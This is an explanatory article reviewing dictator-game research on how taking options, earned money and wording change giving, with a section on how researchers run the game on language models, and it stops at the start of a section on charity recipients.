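# How Taking Options, Earned Money and Wording Change Dictator-Game Giving in People and Language Models

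## What is a dictator game, and what did it seem to measure?

The dictator game is an experiment in which one player, the dictator, decides how to divide a sum of money with a second player, the recipient, who must accept the result. Economists and psychologists have used it since the 1980s to study fairness and altruism. In a common version, an experimenter gives $10 to a pair of strangers, who play once without learning who the other is. The dictator chooses how much to give the recipient, which can be nothing, and keeps the rest. For example, a dictator who gives $3 keeps $7.

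The endowment is the money a player holds before the decision, and the choice set is the range of transfers the dictator can make, here anything from $0 to $10. Bolton, Katok and Zwick point out in *Dictator game giving* (1998) that "game" is a bit of a misnomer, since only one person decides anything. That is also its appeal, because a dictator who cares only about her own earnings does best by keeping all $10, so any giving needs another explanation.

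### Taking rejection out of the picture

The dictator game is a simplified version of the ultimatum game, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze first reported in 1982. In an ultimatum game, the first player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the second player refuses, both get nothing. Even a completely selfish proposer therefore has to consider what the other player will accept. In *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991) model the proposer as choosing the offer x that maximises u(M − x) · F(x), where M is the sum to divide, u is the value the proposer places on the money kept, and F(x) is the proposer's estimate of the chance that the other player accepts x.

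Suppose a proposer in an ultimatum game has $10 to divide, cares only about her own average earnings, and thinks an offer of $2 has a 50% chance of acceptance and an offer of $4 a 90% chance. Offering $2 earns her 8 × 0.5 = $4.00 on average, and offering $4 earns her 6 × 0.9 = $5.40, so she offers $4. Real proposers in developed economies typically offer 40 to 50% of the money. According to Cooper and Kagel's *Other-Regarding Preferences* (2013), the offer that earns a proposer the most is usually around 40 to 45%. It is therefore hard to tell from a nearly equal offer whether a proposer is being fair or protecting her own earnings.

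In the dictator game, the recipient cannot reject any offer, even an offer of zero. The dictator therefore keeps the most money by giving nothing, and fear of rejection cannot explain a gift.

### The first experiments

In *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) wanted to know how common fair behaviour is when nobody can enforce it. They asked 161 psychology students at Cornell University to divide $20 with an anonymous classmate. Each student could either keep $18 and give $2, or keep $10 and give $10. In total, 122 students (76%) chose the even split.

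The experimenters drew eight pairs at random and paid them what they had chosen, so List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, is not quite right to describe this choice as hypothetical. But Bolton and colleagues estimate that each student had only about one chance in twenty of being paid. The two-item menu is a bigger problem, because a student who wanted to give $5 had to give either $2 or $10, and the 76% doesn't show how many students were in that position.

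In the second half of the experiment, which gets less attention, students who had not been picked in the draw could share $10 equally with someone who had split evenly, or $12 equally with someone who had kept $18. Most of them (74%) gave up the extra dollar to share with the fair person. Among students who had split evenly themselves, 88% did so, compared with 31% of those who had kept $18. This is early evidence that people's choices in one money task are related to their choices in another, although the students did the two tasks one after the other in the same classroom.

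In *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994) gave dictators a finer set of choices, with real money at stake. They tested whether fairness alone could explain offers in ultimatum games by running both ultimatum and dictator games, with and without pay. Dictators sat in room A and recipients in room B. The written instructions said that a sum of $5 or $10 "has been provisionally allocated to each pair", and that the person in room A could propose how much each would receive.

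When players were paid, giving differed significantly between the two games, with dictators giving much less than ultimatum proposers. Part of the apparent generosity in the ultimatum game was therefore a response to the threat of rejection. Still, according to Bolton and colleagues' summary of the $10 dictator game, 79% of dictators gave something, 20% gave half, and the most common gift was $3. Cooper and Kagel report zero as the most common dictator offer, which does not fit the $10 figures, but they may have been referring to the $5 game. Doubling the money from $5 to $10 made no detectable difference to the proportion given, but the pattern of giving was different when players were not paid.

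### What people usually give

Many more dictator games followed, and in 2011 Christoph Engel combined the published results in a meta-study, a statistical analysis of many experiments. On average, dictators gave about 28% of the money. About 36% gave nothing, about 17% gave half, and about 5% gave everything away.

In the $10 game that average comes to $2.80, but few people give about that much. More than a third of dictators give nothing, another cluster gives half, and roughly two in five give some other amount. An average can fall because everyone gives a little less or because some people stop giving altogether, and the two would mean different things about the people involved.

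The 28% also depends on which dictator games go into the average. List, drawing on a 2003 survey by the economist Colin Camerer, puts the usual mean nearer 20%, with more than 60% of subjects giving something. Engel's pool includes many variants of the game, with different recipients and procedures, which probably explains most of the gap.

### A taste for fairness, and early doubts

If strategy cannot explain the gifts, the natural inference is that people care about the other player, or about fairness itself. Kahneman and colleagues wrote cautiously that unenforced fairness of this kind lends "some credence" to the idea that even the owners and managers of firms prefer to act fairly. Joseph Henrich and colleagues went further, writing in a 2004 abstract quoted by List that experiments had "emphatically falsified the textbook representation of Homo economicus", the person who cares only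 about material payoffs. Theorists built models that could account for dictators' gifts by assuming that people dislike unequal outcomes.

Giving in a dictator game can be rational. As List notes, the standard axioms of utility theory do not specify whether a person cares about someone else's income. A gift of $3 is therefore evidence only against the added assumption that people are selfish.

Hoffman and colleagues doubted that the gifts showed a private preference for fairness. In the earlier experiments, the two players were strangers, but the experimenter could see how much each dictator gave, so a dictator might worry about looking greedy or not being invited to the next paid experiment. Hoffman and colleagues also disliked the phrase "provisionally allocated" because, read literally, it means the money belongs to both players jointly.

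So the experimenters designed a version in which no one else could know what a dictator gave. Each of fourteen dictators took an unmarked envelope to the back of the room and opened it inside a large cardboard box. Twelve of the envelopes held ten one-dollar bills and ten blank slips of paper, and two held only blank slips. The dictator kept any ten items and returned the other ten, so every envelope came back equally thick, and a recipient who found only paper in an envelope could not tell whether it had ever held money. Of the 36 dictators who played under such "double blind" conditions, two thirds gave nothing and 84% gave either nothing or $1. Two gave half, and one gave $9.

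This result seems to count against a taste for fairness, but not conclusively, since a third of the dictators still gave something. When Bolton and colleagues tested directly whether being observed by the experimenter changes behaviour, they found no evidence that it does. They suggested that one laboratory found much more giving than another because the written instructions differed, which changed the context of the game. If a few sentences of instructions can change how much people give, though, the amount is not a clean measure of how much they value a stranger's income.

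Suppose a dictator gives away $3. On the fairness reading, she does so because of a stable preference, which should show up again whenever the same payoffs are on offer. Most of the evidence only indirectly addresses whether she would still give $3 if the experimenter changed her options, the source of the money, or only the wording. List, for instance, put different people in each version of his experiment. This design can show that the average gift changed, but not which people would have given a different amount in another version, or whether the more generous people would have remained the more generous ones. Answering those questions requires observing the same people more than once.

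### Three changes that are easy to mix up

Suppose both players hold $5 and the dictator has another $5, any part of which she may give away. If she gives nothing, the final payoffs are $10 for her and $5 for the recipient; if she gives $1, they are $9 and $6. Now suppose she may also take $1 from the recipient, for payoffs of $11 and $4. This added choice, called a taking option, leaves every earlier division available, including the one where she gives $1. List ran this comparison and found that far fewer dictators gave anything once they could take. A dictator who cares only about the final payoffs might well switch to taking, but she has no obvious reason to switch from giving $1 to giving nothing.

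A dictator game can be described in different ways without changing its payoffs. In a give frame, the dictator holds $10 and decides how much to hand over. In a take frame, the recipient holds the $10 and the dictator decides how much to remove. Giving $3 and taking $7 both leave the dictator with $7 and the recipient with $3, and both frames allow the same final splits. *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023) describes six dictator games that differ only in the verb used for the available actions: boost, steal, give, donate, take or demand.

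The word "take" is confusing because it is used in both kinds of experiment. A taking option adds new possible final payoffs, while a take frame only changes how the same payoffs are described. If people behave differently in a take frame, the cause must be the description or what it implies about whose money it is.

Experimenters can change where the money came from while keeping the options and the wording fixed. In most dictator games the endowment is a windfall from the experimenter. An earned endowment is money that a player received for work or performance before the game, and it matters whether the dictator, the recipient or both earned it. Earning the *role* of dictator is slightly different. In one of Hoffman and colleagues' treatments, the high scorers on a current-events quiz moved first, and the instructions said they had "earned the right" to do so. That treatment changed both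 the players' history and the wording. The experimenters conceded that it could create experimenter demand, meaning pressure on subjects to do what they think the experimenter wants.

Sorting these changes carelessly can hide a large effect. Engel's meta-study reported no statistically significant effect of taking options. Zhang and Ortmann reworked the analysis in 2014. According to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an online record of replications, Engel's results held up, with the important exception of how he had coded the taking option. In Zhang and Ortmann's own analyses, taking options had a substantial and statistically significant effect.

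### How a language model plays

Researchers run the game on a language model by sending it a text prompt and reading the number in its reply. The prompt usually consists of a system prompt, which holds standing instructions, and a user message, which describes the game. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), the system prompt reads "You are a decision maker. You are paired with another player." The user message then tells the model to divide $100 and to reply with a single whole number, the amount for the other player. *BehaviorBench* (2026) also uses $100, but its system prompt is "You are a player who is playing an economics game." The model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how far the draws stray from the most likely token; at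 zero, the model always picks the most likely one. Above zero, the same prompt can produce $50 on one run and $30 on the next, so researchers repeat it many times. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) wrote ten neutral wordings of the task and ran each ten times at a temperature of 1.0, for up to 100 splits per model in each condition. Those 100 splits all come from one model, so their spread is not comparable to the spread among 100 different people. Normally, no money changes hands either. Foster (2026), who used a different game in *Do Language Models Mix?* and began every decision in a fresh conversation, states that the dollar amounts only specify the payoffs and that nobody receives them. Forsythe and colleagues found that people give differently when the money is imaginary, so a model's unpaid splits are not quite comparable to the gifts of paid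 human dictators.

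## What happens when the dictator may also take money?

In the spring of 2005, List recruited undergraduates at the University of Maryland and put dictators in one room and recipients in another. Every player held $5, and in the baseline treatment dictators could pass on any part of another $5, in steps of fifty cents. The Take ($1) treatment added the option of taking $1 from the recipient. In Take ($5), dictators could take up to $5, which made transferring nothing the midpoint of their options.

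The Earnings treatment had the same choice set as Take ($5), but players earned their money instead of receiving it as a windfall. Players in both rooms first spent 30 minutes sorting and handling mail for a charity's fund-raising drive. Dictators earned $10 for this and recipients earned $5.

Each student took part in only one treatment. In the table, a negative transfer means that dictators took more than they gave. Final earnings include each player's starting money.

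| Treatment | Dictators | Share who gave | Mean transfer | Recipient's mean final earnings | Dictator's mean final earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24 | 71% | $1.33 | $6.33 | $8.67 |
| Take ($1) | 46 | 35% | $0.33 | $5.33 | $9.67 |
| Take ($5) | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 | $2.52 | $12.48 |
| Earnings | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 | $4.00 | $11.00 |

The baseline students behaved like dictators in most other experiments. Adding the option to take $1 halved the share who gave, even though most dictators did not use it. List's averages imply that ten of the 46 dictators in Take ($1) took the dollar, 20 did nothing and 16 gave. The share doing nothing was higher than in the baseline (43% against 29%), although a gap of that size could be chance in groups this small. Presumably the ten takers were mostly people who would have given nothing in the baseline. If so, nearly all the people whom the new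 option kept from giving did nothing instead, and a concern for final payoffs alone does not explain that switch.

Those who still gave were about as generous as before. The average gift among givers was 38% of the available money in the baseline, 31% in Take ($1), 42% in Take ($5) and 40% in Earnings, though only five people gave in Take ($5) and three in Earnings. So the average transfer fell mainly because people stopped giving or began to take, and much less because gifts got smaller.

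### Most dictators could have taken more

Despite the 10% figure, most dictators passed up money they could have taken. In Take ($1), 36 of 46 (78%) left the recipient's dollar alone, when a purely selfish person would have taken it. In Take ($5), List writes that nearly twice as many dictators took the full $5 as had taken the $1, or a little under 20 of 50. Around three in five therefore left the recipient something.

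Some of the dictators who didn't take the full $5 left only fifty cents of it. The median transfer in Take ($5) was −$4.50, so at least half of the dictators took $4.50 or more. List suspected that nearly everyone would take everything with full anonymity and the right wording.

Dictators were much less likely to take earned money. Only 13 of 47 (28%) took anything in the Earnings treatment, while 66% neither gave nor took. In Take ($5), at least 27 of 50 must have taken money, since nobody could take more than $5 and the average transfer could not otherwise have been so low. But the 13 who took earned money took a little over $4 each on average, which was most of what they could take. Working for the money seems to have reduced the number of takers without much reducing the amount each one took.

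Recipients in the Earnings treatment ended up $1.48 better off than those in Take ($5), yet slightly fewer dictators gave. Measuring generosity by counting givers would have missed this improvement. However, because both players earned their money, the treatment can't separate two motives for transferring nothing. A dictator might leave the recipient's $5 alone because the recipient worked for it, and might also refuse to give because she worked for her own $10.

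List proposed that the available choices change the social norm. In the usual game, giving nothing is the most selfish thing a dictator can do with money that someone in authority has just handed her. When she can also take money, giving nothing looks moderate. List called this explanation speculative and wrote that his treatments could not pinpoint the mechanism.

### Bardsley's "artefact"

Nicholas Bardsley found the effect before List did. He presented his experiments at a conference in 2005 and published them in 2008 as *Dictator game giving: altruism or artefact?* List learned of them only while his own paper was under review, so the two results are independent. In Bardsley's treatment closest to List's, the dictator could give up to seven units of money or take up to two. Dictators could take much less than they could give, as in Take ($1), but the option to take still made them less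 willing to give. In *Moral Costs and Rational Choice*, Cox, List and colleagues (2019) reanalysed the data from both studies and found that more than 40% of dictators took money when they could.

Bardsley drew a harsher conclusion from this than List. He argued that if people who give under one set of rules will take under another, their gifts do not reveal a concern for others that exists independently of the experiment. He thought the reversal might occur because people really value an option differently depending on what else is on offer, or because the giving is an artefact of the experiment. He thought his data favoured the artefact explanation. Moffatt and Zevallos (2021), in *A Kuhn–Tucker model for behaviour in dictator games*, describe his interpretation as an experimenter demand effect.

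When an experimenter gives a student $5 and asks how much to pass to a stranger, every answer except zero is a gift. The student may well guess that the study is about giving and that she ought to give. She has less reason to guess this if she can also take money from the stranger.

List's Earnings treatment counts against a simple version of this account, in which dictators infer the study's purpose from the list of options alone. It offered the same transfers as Take ($5), but dictators took about half as often, or less. The half hour of paid work may also have hinted at what the experimenter considered proper, but in that case the list of options is only part of the explanation.

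Halliday (2011), in *Rarer Actions*, used a South African experiment to check whether people simply choose a point partway up whatever range they face. If they do, extending the range downwards should lower every choice, including the largest gifts. The largest gift was 35 points when dictators could only give and 40 when they could also take, and other dictators in the taking version gave 20, 25 and 30. The range alone therefore cannot explain their choices.

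### Does permission to take change whose money it is?

A dictator may not be sure who owns money that an experimenter has just handed out. If she can only give, she may think it belongs to both players and share it, but if she can also take from the other player, she may conclude that all of it is hers. In *Give and Take in Dictator Games*, Cappelen, Nielsen and colleagues (2012) set out to test whether the option to take changes giving by signaling who is entitled to the money.

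The experimenters also tested whether the effect existed outside student laboratories. Statistics Denmark invited randomly selected adults aged 21 to 84 by letter to take part over the internet. Only Statistics Denmark could connect the login codes with names, so the experimenters did not know who had made which choice. Of the 881 participants, 430 made decisions as dictators.

Two treatments copied List's baseline and Take ($5) with larger sums. Each player had 100 Danish kroner (about $17), and the dictator was "provisionally allocated" another 100, the phrase that had bothered Hoffman and colleagues. Dictators could transfer between 0 and 100 kroner in the Give treatment, and in the Take treatment they could also take up to 100.

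In the Work-Give and Work-Take treatments, everyone first counted orange cells in a grid, and players who submitted 12 correct answers within five minutes earned 150 kroner. The two players had then done the same work for the same pay, which should make clear what each deserved. If the taking option matters only because it signals ownership, it should matter much less here.

| Treatment | Dictators | Share who gave | Median transfer (kroner) | Mean transfer (kroner) | Recipient's mean final earnings (kroner) |
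|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give | 111 | 73.9% | 30 | 29.0 | 129.0 |
| Take | 109 | 33.9% | 0 | −21.3 | 78.7 |
| Work-Give | 106 | 70.8% | 40 | 30.6 | 130.6 |
| Work-Take | 104 | 35.6% | 0 | −24.4 | 75.6 |

Adding the option to take money lowered the share of givers by 40 percentage points when participants had not worked for the money and by 35 points when they had, a difference well within chance. Cappelen and colleagues concluded that uncertainty about entitlement cannot explain the effect. They saw two remaining explanations, a wish to show that one is not entirely selfish and a social norm that depends on the available choices.

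This is a good test if the work made dictators see the money as earned. In the work treatments, both players had earned 150 kroner, but the dictator then provisionally held 200 and the recipient 100, so a dictator who did nothing kept 50 kroner that the recipient had earned. A transfer of 50 would have returned it. The median dictator in Work-Give transferred 40, and the average dictator in Work-Take took a further 24. Work also made almost no difference to transfers overall, which Cappelen and colleagues took as a sign that dictators regarded the money as equally owned from the start.

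In List's Earnings treatment, by contrast, work made a large difference, probably because of how the players were paid. List paid dictators twice as much as recipients for the same task, and leaving the money alone let both sides keep exactly what they had been paid. Cappelen and colleagues paid both players the same because, they note, people can disagree about who deserves what when pay for the same task is unequal.

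The Danish results also cast doubt on List's suspicion that anonymity would lead nearly everyone to take everything. Most Danish dictators did not take all they could, even though they were at home and the experimenters did not know who they were. The average dictator in the Take treatment took about a fifth of the recipient's money, compared with half in List's laboratory, but the samples differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to anonymity. The taking option still had an effect under anonymity, so the wish to look good to a watching experimenter can explain at most part of that effect. Anonymity does not rule out Bardsley's account, because participants at home can still guess what a study is about.

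### Is not taking the same as giving?

Suppose a dictator has $10, the recipient has $5, and the dictator may take any of the recipient's money. She takes $3, so she ends with $13 and the recipient with $2. *Taking, giving, and impure altruism in dictator games* (Korenok, Millner and Razzolini, 2014) starts by asking whether she has in effect given the recipient $2, since she could have taken all $5. The answer determines whether an existing theory can explain List's result.

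According to the theory of impure altruism, people give partly because they care about the recipient and partly because giving itself feels good (economists call this feeling "warm glow"). Suppose that leaving money alone produces the same glow as handing it over. In List's baseline, the recipient could not end up with less than $5, so a dictator who left the recipient with $6 had given only $1. In Take ($5), the recipient could end up with nothing, so a dictator who left the recipient with $5 had in effect already given $5. That dictator might feel they had done enough good to take a little. This would explain why recipients earned less in the taking treatment, without the need for a new theory.

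Korenok and colleagues tested this argument's assumption that not taking is the same as giving. They kept the possible final divisions of $20 the same and changed only who held the money at the start. In one treatment the dictator held all $20 and could give, in another the recipient held all $20 and the dictator could take, and in three others the starting split was between these extremes. If the assumption is right, the starting split should make no difference to the final division.

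Cox and colleagues report that recipients earned an average of $4.05 when the dictator began with all the money. As the recipient's starting share increased, the average rose to $5.01, then $5.61, then $6.59. When the recipient began with everything, the average was $6.31, which is not statistically distinguishable from $6.59. Dictators who had to take their money ended up with less than those who started with it. Korenok and colleagues conclude that not taking is not equivalent to giving, and that the "cold prickle" of taking is stronger than the warm glow of giving. On their evidence, warm glow cannot explain List's result in the way they had proposed.

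This result is compatible with List's, even though taking made recipients poorer in Maryland and richer here. List's taking option added final payoffs that were worse for the recipient, while this experiment changed only the starting point. Both results can hold for the same person, who may dislike taking, and so take less than she would otherwise have kept, but also feel no need to give once taking is possible. The experiment makes it hard to maintain that people treat leaving someone a dollar as equivalent to giving them one.

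### When a third person can punish

Halliday ran his version at the University of Cape Town in 2010 with 195 students, and added a third party who could punish the dictator. Every player received 20 points, each worth one rand (about 13 US cents). The dictator had another 80 points and could give the recipient up to 40 of them, in steps of five. In the Take 20 treatment, the dictator could also take the recipient's 20 points. The third party had 40 extra points to spend on punishment, and each point spent removed three from the dictator. Third parties stated how much they would spend on punishing each possible transfer before they learned the dictator's choice.

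The share of dictators who gave fell as usual despite the threat of punishment, from 65% of 34 in the baseline to 29% of 31 in Take 20. The most common transfer was zero in the baseline and −20 in Take 20, where 32% of dictators chose it. Unlike in List's experiment, very few (6.5%) chose zero when they could take. Those who still gave were more generous, averaging 20.6 points compared with 13.4 in the baseline. Perhaps only the keenest givers were left, or perhaps the chance to take made some people want to distance themselves from taking. Halliday leaned towards the second explanation, but nine givers in Take 20 and 22 in the baseline are too few to tell.

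Third parties treated taking as worse than not giving. In Take 20, they spent an average of 8.7 points punishing a dictator who took everything and 4.3 points punishing one who did nothing. In the baseline, where doing nothing was the most selfish choice available, they spent an average of 5.7 points punishing it. The drop from 5.7 to 4.3 is in the direction List's account predicts, since giving nothing should look less bad when something worse is possible. The support is weak, though, because the proportion of third parties who punished a zero transfer did not differ significantly between the treatments.

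On average, dictators in Take 20 ended with more points if they took the maximum than if they did nothing, even after punishment. A dictator who did nothing started with 100 points and lost about 13 to punishment, which left 87. One who took the full 20 points reached 120 and lost about 26, which left 94. Dictators who took the maximum may therefore have judged the risk of punishment correctly.

Some of the punishment makes little sense. In Take 20, 40% of third parties punished a dictator who gave 40 points, the largest gift allowed, compared with 11% in the baseline. This was the only transfer for which the punishment rate differed significantly between the treatments. Across both treatments, 6% of third parties punished every possible choice, and another 37% did not punish some transfers but punished more generous ones. They may have resented or envied the dictator's position, or misunderstood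 the task. With 30 third parties in one treatment and 35 in the other, these results are better evidence about how people punish outright taking than about subtler effects.

### How robust is the effect?

The finding that fewer dictators give when they may also take is about as secure as any in this field. Bardsley, List, Halliday and Cappelen and colleagues found it on three continents, among students and adults up to the age of 84, in laboratories and online. The size of the fall is less certain. List had only 24 dictators in his baseline, so a rough 95% confidence interval for the fall in givers between the baseline and Take ($1) is wide, from 13 to 59 percentage points. The interval for Halliday's comparison is nearly the same, from 13 to 58. The Danish sample was larger, and its interval for the treatments without work is narrower, from 28 to 52 points.

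Some of the variation between studies is real. Cappelen and colleagues used List's proportions in the Take treatment, and 34% of their dictators gave, compared with 10% of his, a gap that chance would rarely produce. Age may explain part of it, since Danes aged 50 or over were about 10 percentage points more likely to give than younger ones. The effect of the taking option did not differ significantly by sex, age or education. But the Danish estimates put the fall at 34 points for men and 44 for women, and they are uncertain enough that a true difference of that size could easily have gone undetected.

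Engel's meta-study found no effect of the taking option, but Zhang and Ortmann (2013), in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, traced this null result to the coding of that option, so the meta-study no longer counts against the effect. Their correction adds little new evidence because the experiments they cite for the taking option are those of List, Bardsley, and Cappelen and colleagues.

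All of these experiments compared different people, but the percentages who gave still limit how many people would give in one version and not in the other. In the Danish treatments without work, 74% of people gave when they could only give, and 34% gave when they could also take. If these sample percentages are treated as exact, at least 40% of people would give in the first version but not in the second. The figure could be as high as 66%, if everyone who does not give in the second version would have given in the first. Between 8% and 34% would give in both. By the same arithmetic, between 61% and 71% of people would give in List's baseline but not in Take ($5).

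So a large share of people must change what they do, but these limits don't identify which people. The 34% of Danes who gave despite being able to take might be the most generous members of the sample, who would also have given the most in the ordinary game. They might equally include people who give only when they can show that they are not takers.

Some later experiments observed the same people more than once. Moffatt and Zevallos gave each of 69 dictators nine tasks in which they could only give and nine in which they could only take. This differs from adding a taking option to a giving game. Cox and colleagues came closer to that comparison with 329 children in Chicago Heights, aged between three and seven, who divided stickers. In random order, each child made one decision in which she could only give, one in which she could only take and one in which she could do either. In the version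 most like List's, the child began with eight stickers and another child with four, and she could give or take up to four, depending on what the decision allowed. Cox and colleagues report that the choices in this experiment and a companion one with university students conflict with standard rational choice theory but fit a rule in which both the starting amounts and the available options shift what people feel they may keep.

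## Does wording matter when the payoffs stay the same?

Suppose one dictator reads "you have $10, give any amount" and another reads "the other player has $10, take any amount". Both dictators can choose the same final splits, so those who care only about final payoffs should leave recipients the same amount under either description.

On average, dictators leave recipients a little more when the choice is worded as taking money from them than when it is worded as giving money to them. Flage (2024), in *Taking games*, pooled 39 experiments with 7,262 decisions by dictators, which yielded 123 effect sizes, each the average amount that one group of dictators left to recipients. Dictators left 27.5% of the money in the give frame and 35.5% in the take frame, or $2.75 and $3.55 out of $10.

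Flage also expresses the difference as d = 0.26, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals in the same group vary. Since the difference is 80 cents, the standard deviation is about $3. Giving therefore varies far more among dictators who read the same instructions than it does, on average, between the two frames.

### Which experiments are in the average?

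Of the 123 averages, 69 come from take frames and 54 from give frames. Flage based the d of 0.26 on the 54 cases in which the same experiment used both frames, so the result does not depend on comparing different groups, such as Kenyan adults and American students. In 52 of these cases, the possible final payoffs stayed the same and only the starting position changed. In the other two, the experimenters kept the starting money fixed and changed the possible payoffs, so more than the frame changed.

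Flage left out games with a taking option, such as List's, because that option changes what a dictator can do. Flage also excluded experiments in which players could reciprocate or punish, and one in which dictators chose whether to play a giving or a taking game.

Before these exclusions, Flage counted 14 studies in which dictators were significantly more generous in the take frame, three in which they were significantly less generous, and 16 with no significant difference. Flage excluded two of the three studies that found less generosity because they involved reciprocity, and lists the third as having only eight participants.

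The 16 null results are weaker evidence against the effect than they seem, because most of these experiments were too small to detect it. By a standard calculation, an experiment needs about 230 dictators in each frame to have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.26.

Publication bias could have inflated the average, since clear results are easier to publish, but there is little sign that it created the effect. The unpublished experiments in the pool showed effects of about the same size as the published ones. Among the roughly fifteen statistically significant comparisons, a large share had p-values far below the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-values would bunch just under the threshold if researchers had adjusted their analyses until the results passed. If small experiments with null results had gone unpublished, small experiments would show larger effects than big ones, but they did not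 (Egger's test for this pattern gave p = 0.91). A second averaging method that is less sensitive to publication bias also gave 0.26. Flage did not preregister the analysis.

### How much of the effect is wording?

About 70% of the variation among the 54 comparisons behind this average reflects real differences between experiments. In the usual version of the game, with a windfall, an ordinary recipient and a normal stake, Flage's estimate of d falls to 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03 to 0.27. That is a difference of roughly 50 cents out of $10, and an experimenter would need about 700 dictators in each frame to detect it reliably.

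The effect was larger when the recipient was a charity, which added 0.34 to d, and when players earned the money, which added 0.57, although these estimates rest on only six and nine comparisons, respectively. The result for earned money is also hard to attribute to wording, because in those experiments the dictator had earned the money in the give frame and the recipient had earned it in the take frame. Dictators who left money with the person who earned it may have been responding to who earned it rather than to the wording.

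The effect was about the same size whether the same people saw both frames or different people saw each one. Comparisons using the same people can show whether individuals change their behaviour, but there were only nine of them, so that estimate is imprecise.

In ten comparisons, the instructions used neutral verbs such as "transfer" instead of "give" and "take". Flage found no significant difference between these comparisons and the rest, and concluded that the take frame does not work through experimenter demand. The data are too limited to support that conclusion, because the verbs may explain much of the effect or none of it. Flage estimates that neutral verbs reduce d by 0.15, which would eliminate the whole effect in the familiar version of the game, but the margin of error runs from a reduction of about 0.48 to an increase of about 0.18.

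Dictators seem to dislike taking. Korenok, Millner and Razzolini (2018) let dictators pick their own game, which is why Flage excluded the experiment. A large majority preferred a giving game to a taking game with identical possible payoffs, and many would give up a substantial part of their money to avoid having to take.

### Why does adding a taking option have the opposite effect?

Recipients end up with more when experimenters replace giving with taking, but with less when experimenters add taking to giving. These effects are compatible for the same reason that Korenok and colleagues' results are compatible with List's. Adding a taking option lowers the minimum the recipient can end up with, while a take frame changes only who starts with the money. The same person could therefore give $3 of her own $10, leave $4 when the other player starts with the $10, and give nothing when she can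 either give or take.

### Six verbs for one choice

A take frame usually changes both the verb and who holds the money at the start. Capraro and Vanzo (2019), in *The power of moral words*, changed only the verb. They told 567 people in the United States, recruited through the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk, that 50 cents was available. The dictator could either have all of it or let the other participant have all of it. Because the choice was all-or-nothing, the experimenters could switch a single word between versions, so that one dictator chose between "steal" and "don't steal" and another between "boost" and "don't boost". The instructions did not specify who held the 50 cents at the start.

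In a second study, 221 other people rated every action from "extremely wrong" to "extremely right". Capraro and Vanzo converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1, then subtracted the rating of the selfish action from that of the generous one. For "steal", they subtracted the rating of stealing from the rating of not stealing. A larger gap means people see a greater moral difference between the two choices.

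| Verb | Share who left the 50 cents to the other person | Moral gap, relative to "boost" |
|---|---|---|
| Boost | 5.0% | 0 |
| Give | about 9% | 0.11 |
| Donate | about 12% | 0.16 |
| Demand | about 15% | 0.28 |
| Take | about 15% | 0.44 |
| Steal | 29.5% | 0.77 |

Capraro and Vanzo report exact shares only for "boost" and "steal". The other shares and all the moral gaps are approximations calculated from the paper's regression coefficients.

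"Steal" produced significantly more generosity than any other verb, and "boost" produced significantly less than "demand" or "take". The other differences could be due to chance, including the one between "give" and "take", although it is in the same direction as Flage's average. With around 95 people per verb, the experiment could not reliably detect a difference of six percentage points.

The larger a wording's moral gap, the larger its share of generous choices. The raters had not made the choices themselves, so they cannot have been justifying their own behaviour. Capraro and Vanzo conclude that dictators weigh how right the generous action seems and how wrong the selfish one does against what generosity would cost them.

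One piece of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They compared the verbs two at a time and found that the moral ratings predicted behaviour at exactly the same significance levels as the verbs themselves. This was inevitable because each verb has a single average rating, so with only two verbs the rating is just another label for the verb. The informative test is whether one relationship fits all six verbs. The relationship does fit well, but six verbs is a small sample, and "steal" accounts for much of the pattern.

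The verbs may also suggest who owns the money. "Steal", for example, implies that the 50 cents already belongs to the other participant. Capraro and Vanzo acknowledge that they cannot tell from their results how words change moral judgments, but they suggest a sense of ownership as one possible explanation. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber had earlier linked give and take frames to ratings of what is socially appropriate.

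### Labels that made no detectable difference

Wording is known to affect cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate and each earns more by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Players cooperate more when experimenters call it the "Community Game" than when they call it the "Wall Street Game". But the friendly name may work only by leading each player to expect cooperation from the other. According to Capraro and Vanzo, Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) found that the effect vanished when players moved one after the other, so that the second did not have to guess what the first would do.

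A dictator doesn't have to guess what the recipient will do, so a label can change her decision only by changing what she wants or thinks proper. In *Do people care about social context?* (2013), Anna Dreber and colleagues tested social labels on dictators in a laboratory and on Mechanical Turk and found no detectable effect. Flage lists their sample as 479, the second largest in the literature. Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz (2020) also reported no framing effects in the dictator game, though they did report them in the prisoner's dilemma.

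These results make it doubtful that social labels have a large effect on dictators. They can't rule out a small one, since even a study with a sample of 479 could easily miss an effect of d = 0.15. They also don't contradict the result for "steal", which implies that the dictator is doing something wrong, as most labels do not.

### Do men and women respond differently?

An average can stay the same because large changes cancel out, as Chowdhury, Jeon and Saha (2017) found in *Gender Differences in the Giving and Taking Variants of the Dictator Game*. They recruited 140 dictators at the University of East Anglia, half of them women, and gave either the dictator or the recipient access to £10. The instructions used the word "transfer" in both frames. Recipients received an average of £2.07 in the give frame and £2.13 in the take frame.

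Men, however, left £2.12 in the give frame and £1.00 in the take frame, while women left £2.01 and £3.26. From the give frame to the take frame, the share of men who left nothing rose from 22% to 60%, and the share of women who did so fell from 38% to 22%. Chowdhury and colleagues suggested that men feel more entitled to money and that women respond more to who already has it, but they did not measure either tendency.

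Each of these averages comes from just 35 people, and the main result did not replicate. Von Blanckenburg, Tebbe and Iseke (2023), in *Giving and taking in dictator games*, used the same design with German students and found that men left similar amounts in the two frames, as did women. As in the original experiment, men were more likely than women to leave nothing in the take frame. So the take frame may lead some men to leave nothing, but there is no good evidence that it generally moves men and women in opposite directions.

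### When the recipient is a charity

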